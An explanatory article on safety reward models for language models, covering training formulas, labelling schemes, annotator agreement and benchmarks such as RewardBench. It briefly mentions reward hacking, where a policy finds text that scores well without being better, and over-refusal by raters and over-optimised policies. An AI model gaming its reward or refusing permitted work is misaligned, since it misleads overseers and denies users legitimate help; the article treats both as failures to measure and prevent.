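# Multi-dimensional safety reward models for rating language model responses

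## What a safety reward model does and why it gives several scores

A safety reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. It reads a prompt and a response and scores how safe the response is. Developers use these models to train chatbots, block harmful answers on live services and grade other models. A multi-dimensional safety reward model outputs several scores, one for each criterion (such as privacy, hate or dangerous advice), and a formula usually combines them into one score.

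A safety reward model has to take the prompt as input along with the response. "Yes, twice a day is fine" is harmless as a reply to a question about brushing teeth but dangerous as a reply to a question about taking the maximum dose of a painkiller.

### From text to a score

An ordinary language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, which summarises the text up to that point. A final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a much smaller one, called a head, that produces a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes this replacement. The head computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state of the last token and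 so summarises both the prompt and the response. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,097 parameters (4,096 in $w$, plus $b$), while the rest of the model has billions.

At the start $w$ is random and the score means nothing. It gets its meaning from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to labels by assuming that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

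$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.73. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $c$ marks the response the annotator chose and $r$ the one the annotator rejected. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap between the scores. Repeated updates eventually put B above A. Training usually updates the whole language model along with the head.

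Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73, and a zero on this scale has no meaning. This is a problem for safety, where people want to know whether a response is acceptable as well as which of two is worse. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) addressed it with a cost model, in which higher means more harmful, and a safe or unsafe label on every response. They trained the model as if each unsafe response had been judged more harmful than an imaginary response with a cost of exactly zero, and each safe response less harmful. The cost model they used for evaluation, trained on data from all three rounds of their experiment, put 85.8% of test responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025)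 objects that the pairwise part of the loss requires one response to get a higher cost even when both are harmless, and it lists safe responses that the Dai model scored as unsafe.

### Three uses and what each demands

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training, or policy model, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

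$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A response that the policy now writes twenty times as often as the frozen copy would has a log ratio of 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that costs it 0.3 points of reward. One purpose of the penalty, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is to keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model saw in its own training. Further out, the scores are guesswork, and the policy may find text that scores well without being any better (reward hacking).

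Training needs a graded score because the algorithm learns from differences between responses. If a rater gives 0.99 to all eight responses to a prompt, the algorithm learns almost nothing from them. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing raters don't provide suitable graded scores, because safety classifiers give probabilities bunched near 0 and 1 and judges that reason at length give probabilities that are too flat. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against different raters, multiplying each rater's score by a helpfulness score. Under a safety policy for a language-learning service, the model trained with a prompted judge scored 0.93 for safety and 3.0 for helpfulness, while the one trained with their own graded reward model scored 0.83 and 4.7. The second model scored higher on their combined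 measure (3.9 against 2.8), but the first was safer, so which is better depends on how much helpfulness one would give up for safety. Dai and colleagues also found evidence in favor of graded scores. Harmlessness improved much less when they used a safety classifier's raw outputs as the cost than when they used their cost model.

A filter on a live service needs a reliable threshold. Stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't harm a filter as long as their order stays the same, whereas the same distortion changes what a policy learns. Because most traffic is innocent, even a tiny false-unsafe rate (the share of safe responses that the rater labels unsafe) affects many people. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. To limit refusals of innocent users,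 they set thresholds at the point where a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while an earlier one had refused 0.38%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, those rates would mean 500 and 3,800 interventions a day.

When an evaluator grades other models, its errors affect the published results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses an ensemble of raters to grade responses to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The ensemble passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those rates, a system that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time would appear to do so 42% of the time, and a system that does so 20% of the time would appear to be at 47%. The absolute figures are nearly useless, but the two systems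 would still rank in the right order if the error rates were the same for both. The benchmark therefore grades each system against a fixed reference, though the paper acknowledges that the errors may vary by attack, hazard and system.

### Four kinds of rater

| Rater | Output | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | A label such as safe or unsafe, with a probability behind it | Labels on single responses |
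| Scalar reward model | One number with no fixed range | Preference pairs |
| Multi-head reward model | One number per safety dimension, usually also a combined one | Ratings on each dimension |
| Prompted judge | A verdict in words or in token probabilities | No special training; the criteria are in the prompt |

*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-head reward model as a shared language model with $R$ outputs, or heads, $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_R$, each between 0 and 1 and tied to one safety rule. The model combines these scores in a weighted sum $\phi = \sum_k w_k \psi_k$, whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The heads share almost all of their computation, so an extra score adds almost none at run time.

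A prompted judge can also give several scores. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), six language models each answered six yes-or-no questions about a response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it carried warnings, and gave a one-line explanation for each answer. A judge like this takes an afternoon to set up, but a yes or no is a poor training reward, so developers often use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does this with a classifier, dividing the probability of the token "safe" by the summed probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar with a judge on ten kinds of harm. Both methods produce a number that a training algorithm can use. How good that number is depends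 on calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

The evidence on calibration is more mixed than the argument against classifiers suggests. On responses judged under unfamiliar safety policies, Jiang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.08 for their reward model and 0.16 for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier. On WildGuardMix, a more conventional safety dataset, the classifier's error was slightly lower, at 0.042 compared with 0.047 for the reward model.

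### Why several scores

People agree more, though still imperfectly, when the question is narrower. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, such as "Do not offer financial advice." They had pairs of raters judge 1,078 dialogues against the specific rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for whether any of the specific harm rules was broken. Dai and colleagues found a smaller effect when they separated only helpfulness and safety. Their annotators agreed 61.7% of the time on which response was better overall, 69.0% on which was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer.

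Better labels should produce better reward models, and the Sparrow team's results are consistent with this. A model that judged one named rule at a time separated violating from clean dialogues with an AUC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.77 for a general safety classifier. With half the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up the question, because the two models also differed in design (one answered yes or no in text, the other used a linear head). The test set was also small, with only about 160 dialogues.

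Training a reward model to combine conflicting aims in one score may also make it less accurate. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both. On easy helpfulness comparisons, the joint models did about as well as the helpfulness-only ones in one test (88% correct against 87%) and worse in another (72% against 79%). On one set of pairs built to catch superficially helpful answers, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the joint models 21%. Even when the joint models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero. These results favour separate scores, but perhaps not separate heads on a shared model, because the interference came from neurons that both aims used, and the heads would share those neurons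 too. The models tested were also far smaller than any in commercial use.

Separate scores also have a practical use, because they let an operator handle different harms differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that names the policy category behind each verdict, lets an operator block a clear cyber-abuse prompt automatically and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a person. Separate scores also show where a system is failing. Sparrow broke its rules only 8% of the time overall when human testers attacked it, but its training had not helped with stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions or insults, and the team had collected less data for all five.

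### What they cost

Rating a response on twenty rules, with two raters per rule, takes forty judgments. Glaese and colleagues limited each rater to five rules per dialogue to avoid fatigue. Many teams now use a large language model as the rater, which removes the fatigue but adds the model's own errors. A long list of rules also wastes effort, because most rules are irrelevant to any given prompt, while a short list leaves gaps. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from this dilemma. When Sparrow's testers probed for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms that no specific rule covered, which is a good reason to keep one general score beside the specific ones.

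The scores also overlap. *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier MLCommons benchmark, gives the example of a response endorsing violent crime against a certain race, which belongs under both hate and violent crime. Adding the two scores penalises the response twice for one offence, which may or may not be what the designer wants.

Someone has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose a response scores 0.20 on privacy, 0.98 on hate and 0.95 on dangerous advice, where higher means safer. Its plain average is 0.71, the same as that of a response scoring 0.71 on all three, although the first response may reveal someone's home address. More accurate individual scores would not fix this, because averaging would still hide the low privacy score.

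### How the design developed

Early reward models gave a single score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the linear layer on a language model and the KL penalty. In April 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported policies that had over-optimised for harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. The team partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts. Sparrow followed in September with ratings for each rule. It used one model without separate heads for the rules. The model read the rule as text along with the dialogue, and the training reward averaged its scores over the rules. A year later, Dai and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their annotators checked 14 categories of harm, but used them only to decide whether to label a response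 safe or unsafe.

In 2023 and 2024, general-purpose reward models began using separate heads to score attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Researchers soon added a gating network to weight these scores for each prompt. Safety researchers adopted the design and replaced the attributes with rules, as in the ten-rule model of Li, Chen and colleagues. By 2026, Jiang and colleagues had returned to a design closer to Sparrow's, in which the model receives the rules as text and an operator can change them without retraining it.

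## Choosing the safety dimensions and labelling responses

Whether a safety reward model has a head for each rule or reads the rules as text, someone first has to write the rules and label responses against them. Errors at this stage are hard to find later because the model learns to reproduce mistakes in its labels, and a test set that the same people labelled in the same way will contain the same mistakes.

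### The list of dimensions

Two public datasets from Peking University use different sets of harm categories. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators check each question and answer against 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 categories and adds three levels of severity. Its list adds cybercrime, human trafficking and environmental damage, but drops the separate headings for self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. A developer who wants a self-harm score would therefore have to relabel the later dataset.

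Both lists contain overlapping categories. The correlation between the labels for hate speech and discrimination in BeaverTails is 0.41, and between those for economic crime and white-collar crime in PKU-SafeRLHF it is 0.55. Even in the second pair, one label accounts for only about 30% of the variance in the other, so neither looks redundant. The real overlap is probably larger, because annotators who are unsure which of two similar categories applies will choose one more or less at random, which lowers the correlation. Ji, Hong and colleagues describe a trade-off between making categories fine-grained and keeping them distinct.

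Short lists of safety categories leave gaps. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merged the lists behind ten earlier test sets into 44 categories. GPT-4 sorted the existing prompts into a draft list, then four of the researchers read everything it had put under "Others" and added or split categories until all four were satisfied. Anyone drawing up a list can copy this procedure, since the size of the "Others" pile shows how much the list misses. Fine categories also let an operator drop one, such as legal advice, without affecting the rest. The drawback is that some categories have little data. Across the ten test sets, self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud, and the team had to write new prompts to reach ten per category. Ten prompts may be enough to test a chatbot on a category, but they are far too few to train a reward model head for it.

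Labelling responses against many safety rules is now harder than writing the rules. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. When they repeated the extraction five times for five of the languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. By contrast, checking PKU-SafeRLHF's 265,000 question-and-answer pairs against 19 categories takes about five million decisions, and 44 categories would take almost twelve million. Li, Gao and colleagues avoid checking every rule by selecting only a few from a large pool for each comparison.

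A safety dimension is worth labelling separately when operators would act on it differently and annotators can tell it apart from similar dimensions. Self-harm clearly qualifies, because a user in danger needs a helpline more than a blocked response. For most chatbots, operators would probably treat economic crime and white-collar crime the same way, and annotators would probably struggle to tell them apart.

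A category's name is a poor guide to what its labels cover. Under the BeaverTails instructions, the violence category includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. The privacy category includes giving out details about the user's own relatives, because the model can't identify them. It excludes reasonable public information about public figures. A developer who trains a violence head on these labels also builds in the rule about demonstrations, even if they don't want it.

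### The unit of the label

Suppose a user wants to embarrass a rude neighbour in front of her colleagues and asks a chatbot how to find out where she works. The chatbot replies: "I can't support harassment. Most people do list their employer on networking sites, though, so try her name and your town. Someone that petty has it coming." Four common labelling schemes would record this reply differently.

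| Scheme | Possible label | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no per category | Privacy: yes. Insult: yes. All others: no | How bad each offence is |
| One severity level | Minor | Which rule the reply broke |
| Score from 0 to 1 per rule (1 is safe) | Privacy 0.4, insult 0.7, violence 1.0 | Little in principle, but annotators may not share a sense of what 0.4 means |
| Preference pair | Worse than a reply suggesting a talk with the neighbour | Whether either reply is acceptable, and why one is worse |

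A yes-or-no label is quick to collect, but it doesn't record severity. A tasteless joke and a recruiting speech for a violent movement get the same label if both break the hate rule. Counting the flagged categories doesn't reliably measure severity either. Ji, Liu and colleagues found that a response flagged in several categories was not necessarily more harmful than a response flagged in one.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelling answers only as safe or unsafe can hide changes in how unsafe they are. OpenAI trained one version of a model to refuse unsafe requests and another to help as far as the safety policy allowed. Human reviewers, three to five for each comparison, then rated answers to prompts about illicit behaviour as 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe). If 2 and 3 both count as safe,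 the share of safe answers rose from 87% in the first version to 90% in the second, while the share rated 0 fell by a third. Between two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the safe share rose from 85% to 90% and the share rated 0 halved.

The same reviewers compared pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful one and then the one that better balanced helping against avoiding harm. Helpfulness, unlike safety, often needs only a ranking. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings reflect their own sense of danger rather than compliance with it. A separate automatic grader in the study scored harmfulness from 0 to 3, with 3 as the worst, and combined the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Pooling its scores with the reviewers' safety ratings without checking the direction of each scale would teach a rater to prefer dangerous answers.

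Defining severity levels requires value judgments. In PKU-SafeRLHF, minor harm breaks no law and needs no outside help, moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. The death of one person counts as moderate, while a leak of millions of personal records counts as severe. That ordering might suit a government but not a companionship app. The guidelines also contradict their own definitions in a worked example that grades advice to beat a classmate with an iron rod as minor, although assault is plainly illegal. A classifier that the team trained on these labels had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe and only 0.49 for minor. The loose definition of minor harm may be part of the reason for its low score.

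Other scales separate what a single level mixes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) grades potential harm from 1 (negligible) to 7 (death or complete financial ruin), and the answer's warnings and safeguards on a second seven-point scale. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gives each response a separate severity from 0 to 3 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus a mark for relevance. Separate severities are probably the best labels for a multi-head rater, since each head gets its own graded target. They also make labelling harder, because annotators must learn the severity boundaries in every category.

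Scores between 0 and 1 often come from models, which can produce them by averaging. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages, a language model spreads its probability over five labels from "Safe" to "Harmful", and the harm score is the expected value

$$h(x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, s_c, \qquad s_c \in \{0,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1\}.$$

A response scores 0.5 if the model confidently labels it "Sensitive", the middle label, or if the model splits its probability equally between perfectly safe and fully harmful. A head trained on $h$ gets the same target in both cases, so the five probabilities are worth storing as well.

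Preference pairs work well for fine distinctions but don't show how safe each response is in absolute terms, so Dai and colleagues added safety labels to theirs. PKU-SafeRLHF does the same. In one of its published examples, both responses explain how to break into a government database and are labelled "severe", while the preference label records only which one is less harmful.

### Refusals, partial answers and several harms at once

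A safety label alone doesn't distinguish a good refusal from a bad one. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a depressed user who asks about ways to die. "It is against my policy" and a kind reply with a crisis line are both low in harm, but only the second helps the user. Yuan and colleagues' automatic helpfulness grader separates such cases with a four-point rubric: 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer.

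Xie and colleagues label partial compliance by its substance alone. A response that directly assists with an unsafe request counts as fulfilling it, even if it opens with a refusal or a moral warning, and a response that begins "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal. The reply about the neighbour would count as fulfilment. This rule protects against a rater learning to reward disclaimers, but it doesn't distinguish a response that gives a little harmful information from one that gives complete instructions, so it works best with a severity scale.

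Deflections, in which a chatbot changes the subject without helping or objecting, are harder to label. Under the BeaverTails instructions, a response to a prejudiced question is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who labelled DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, marked such deflections as safe. A developer who merged the two datasets would be training on contradictory labels. More data would not fix this, because the developer has to decide in the safety policy which label is right.

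When a response causes several harms, annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF may leave out the milder ones if the harms differ greatly in severity. In the guidelines' example, a response with serious violence and slight psychological harm gets no label for psychological harm. This is reasonable for someone reading the dataset, but it causes a problem when training a multi-head rater, because the psychological-harm head learns that slight psychological harm is safe whenever a worse harm is present. Developers can avoid this by treating unmarked categories on unsafe responses as unknown and leaving them out of the corresponding head's loss.

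### How far the human labels agree

More than 70 crowdworkers labelled BeaverTails, producing 333,963 labels on 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, or more than three per pair. They agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a pair was safe but only 60.9% of the time on which response was less harmful. Some of this agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

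Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time. This gives a kappa of about 0.63. For the comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.22.

Raw agreement percentages are most misleading when nearly every item in a sample has the same label. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health counselling by chatbots, a language model's harm labels matched those of two experts 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. The 100 test dialogues all came from harmful categories, so a rater that always answered "harmful" would also have had a high percentage of matches.

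Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF remained inconsistent even after extensive training, so the team brought in GPT-4. For each of the 265,000 prompt-response pairs, which covered 44,600 prompts, GPT-4 suggested labels with reasons, and one of 28 full-time annotators made the decision. The annotators also made 166,800 comparisons between responses. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of the finished labels and sent back any batch with a pass rate under 80%. A human quality team checked 10% and the researchers another 5–10%, both requiring a pass rate of at least 85%, so a batch could pass every check with about 15% of its labels in dispute.

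Ji, Hong and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for GPT-4 and 88.2% for the project manager. These respectable figures don't come from independent judgments, because the annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which people who saw a model's label tended to defer to it, became more confident and worked no faster. GPT-4 also acted as inspector, so labels that resembled its own were more likely to pass inspection.

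The team's classifier matched the dataset's safe or unsafe labels 93% of the time, more often than any two groups of inspectors matched each other. The classifier may have learned GPT-4's labelling patterns as well as the safety rules, although the inspectors' agreement figures could also cover harder judgments than safe or unsafe. A simple precaution is to have people label a few hundred responses without any suggestion and to keep those for testing.

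### Labels written by a language model

Model labels can cost far less than human labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German TikTok, 25,000 labels from a GPT model cost $29, while 530 human labels cost $44, about seventy times as much per label. Three of the four classifiers in the study did better with the 25,000 model labels than with the full human set, which cost $316.

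The savings came with a larger share of high-confidence mistakes. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their mistakes with confidence above 0.90, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT labels and 21–39% for those trained on labels from a Qwen model. In a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person, these mistakes would go unreviewed. The Qwen model also flagged too much on topics full of metaphor, and a classifier trained on its labels would tend to do the same.

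Studies differ widely on how well language models agree with people. For *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models and three people scored 80 examples on twenty safety principles, each from 1 to 5. On the final responses, a model and a person gave the same score 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people did (84.3%). In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language models agreed with human raters only 62–71% of the time, and below 60% on self-harm. Others have reported much higher agreement for scoring responses one at a time, so the task probably explains part of the gap. It is sensible to measure agreement on each dimension separately before using a model to label it.

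Different models also label the same responses differently. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, and each pair conflicted on 10–20% of the responses. Teams often respond by using several models, but the result depends on how they combine the labels. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a majority vote of three models determines whether a response is labelled unsafe, but a harm category is included if any one of them assigns it. If each model wrongly adds a given category 5% of the time, independently of the others, the union wrongly includes it 14% of the time. The team also chose the three models by how well their labels matched those from WildGuard, an earlier moderation tool, so they could easily miss the same harms as that tool.

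Zhao and colleagues used a stricter filter. They gave five models from five companies the relevant rule and kept an item only if at least four agreed on its label. People agreed with the remaining labels 81.6% of the time on average. The filter removes cases on which the models disagree, whether or not people do. It also leaves fewer examples of the doubtful responses on which a rater most needs training.

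### Disagreement that checking won't remove

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is unclear, or people hold different values. They looked for these causes in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated every conversation. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even when the chatbot behaved well, a mistake that clearer instructions would fix. Others objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the policy didn't clearly address.

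Differences in values are harder to deal with. For most demographic groups in DICES, rules could identify responses that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote erases these disagreements. But group membership is a weak predictor of an individual's judgement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range. The study covered only prompts, so ratings of responses may follow a different pattern, but the results suggest assigning extra annotators to borderline items instead of spreading them evenly. Keeping every individual label takes almost no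 extra effort and lets a developer change the voting rule later.

### Whose responses to label

All the responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. PKU-SafeRLHF used three Alpaca models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, built on successive generations of Meta's Llama. The team avoided commercial-style chat models because it wanted a training history that outsiders could inspect and models it could afford to retrain. Those are good reasons for a research dataset, but a rater trained only on this data gets few examples of the long, careful, partly compliant answers that current models write.

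Newer models also fail in less obvious ways. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks and found that 42.7% of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. More of the remaining failures are borderline, where labels are least reliable. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for harm ratings of GPT-4o's responses but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that ratings varied more for GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models than for GPT-4o.

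Part of that gap may come from the scale. The most common disagreement in the 2025 study was between 0 (a complete refusal) and 1 (a harmless but engaged reply), which has little to do with harm. Recording refusal in a separate field would remove this disagreement. Alpha also tends to fall when nearly all the responses are harmless, because there is little real variation to agree on.

Fresh responses may be more useful than a large stock of old ones. Saha and colleagues trained four small chatbots (1–2 billion parameters) on preference pairs made from each model's own latest responses and labelled by automatic raters. These chatbots were 12–17% safer than versions trained on about 70,000 comparisons from the Peking University data, and needed as little as an eleventh of the data. The experiment changed the prompts, responses and labeller together, and it trained chatbots rather than raters,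 so it can't show how much the freshness of the responses contributed.

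## Setting the tests before training the rater

Once a team has labelled its responses, it is better off fixing the tests and the pass marks before it trains the rater. If it chooses them afterwards, it can easily keep whichever version of the rater happens to do well on the test it is using. Fixing them first also shows early on which safety dimensions have too few labels to test.

### What each measure hides

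Most published results for reward models are pair accuracies, the share of preference pairs in which the rater gives the better response the higher score. Pair accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so scores of 5.01 and 5.00 count the same as 9 and 1. It also compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose a rater adds ten points to every response to a cooking question. The extra points cancel within each pair, so the rater could order every pair correctly and still score an unsafe answer about cooking above a safe answer about explosives. No single threshold could then filter out the unsafe answer and keep the safe one.

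False-safe and false-unsafe rates describe a rater at one threshold. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so either rate alone means little. Like yes-or-no labels, neither rate measures severity.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes a rater's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of unsafe responses that the rater catches against the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The area under it is the probability that the rater scores a random safe response as safer than a random unsafe one. A filter, however, operates at a single point near the left end of the curve. Suppose that safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.99. A filter that can flag only 0.1% of safe responses will then miss 42% of the unsafe ones.

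To measure calibration error, testers sort responses into bins by the rater's stated probability of harm and compare each bin with what the labels show:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert p_b - f_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ responses fall in bin $b$, $p_b$ is their average stated probability and $f_b$ is the share that are actually unsafe. If 5% of the test responses are unsafe, a rater that gives every response a 5% chance of being unsafe has a calibration error of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish unsafe responses from safe ones. So it also helps to check whether a rater is more confident when its verdicts are right than when they are wrong. *VERA* (2026) reports this check for two Qwen judges on general chat comparisons. The AUC of their stated confidence was between 0.53 and 0.57, little better than guessing, and using a panel of three judges didn't change that.

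An average over several dimensions can hide a collapse in one of them. In another experiment in *VERA*, periodic retraining on new judgments lowered a judge's average on RewardBench 2, a six-domain benchmark described below, only from 66.9% to 65.2%, but its safety accuracy fell from 81% to 50% while the other five domains improved. A short period of further training on 900 randomly chosen pairs brought safety accuracy back to 81% on held-out items.

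A test set needs harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, preferably ones that look harmful. A set of only dangerous requests can't detect it, because a rater that always prefers a refusal would get a perfect score.

### The original RewardBench safety set

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the most widely used test of reward models. Its safety section has 740 pairs in five subsets. The table gives the accuracy that Li, Gao and colleagues reported for Skywork-8B, the scalar reward model on which they built their own rater.

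| Subset | Pairs | Better response | Skywork-8B | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Refusal | 77.2% | 105 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | 95.0% | 95 |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal | 98.0% | 98 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | 95.5% | 147 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Answer | 96.4% | 241 |

Do Not Answer is an earlier collection of questions that chatbots should decline. The two Refusals subsets come from a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI was developing at the time, and they pair a refusal with dangerous or offensive text. XSTest checks for exaggerated caution. It mixes prompts that deserve a refusal with harmless prompts that contain trigger words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

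The section score weights each subset by its number of pairs:

$$\frac{136(77.2)+100(95.0)+100(98.0)+154(95.5)+250(96.4)}{740} = 92.7$$

A refusal is the better response in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a rater that always prefers refusals scores 66% and one that always prefers compliance scores 34%. Averaging the should-refuse and should-respond accuracies with equal weight would give both raters 50%, and Skywork-8B 93.6%.

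Some real raters come close to these extremes. Lambert and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-14B-Chat chose correctly on 90% of Do Not Answer but only 42% of XSTest Should Respond. UltraRM-13B, trained mainly for helpfulness, scored 95% on Should Respond and 18% on Refusals Dangerous. The averages in the paper's safety table don't match the weighting it describes. For the Qwen model, the table gives 76.3%, but weighting by the pair counts gives 71.2%, so recomputing the averages from the subsets is safer.

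Small subsets also make for noisy scores. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Skywork-8B's score on the 136 Do Not Answer pairs has a standard error of 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 84%. A team that used this subset to pick the best of 20 equally good checkpoints could overrate it by nearly 7 points by chance, if the checkpoints' errors were independent. On all 740 pairs, the standard error is about 1 point. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists RewardBench safety scores for eleven raters, and the top six score between 91.5% and 92.7%. The top two differ by 0.1 points, which is less than one pair.

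None of the five subsets corresponds to a dimension such as privacy or medical advice, so a team building a multi-head rater needs its own test for each head. With about 400 pairs per dimension, the team could estimate an accuracy near 90% to within 3 points. Measuring rare errors takes more data. To show with 95% confidence that a head wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of safe responses, the team would need to test it on about 3,000 safe responses and get no false alarms.

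### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have tended to use other benchmarks alongside RewardBench rather than replace it. *RM-OPD* (October 2026), for example, still reports results on RewardBench as well as on RewardBench 2 (450 safety samples), RM-Bench (3,969) and RMB (7,064).

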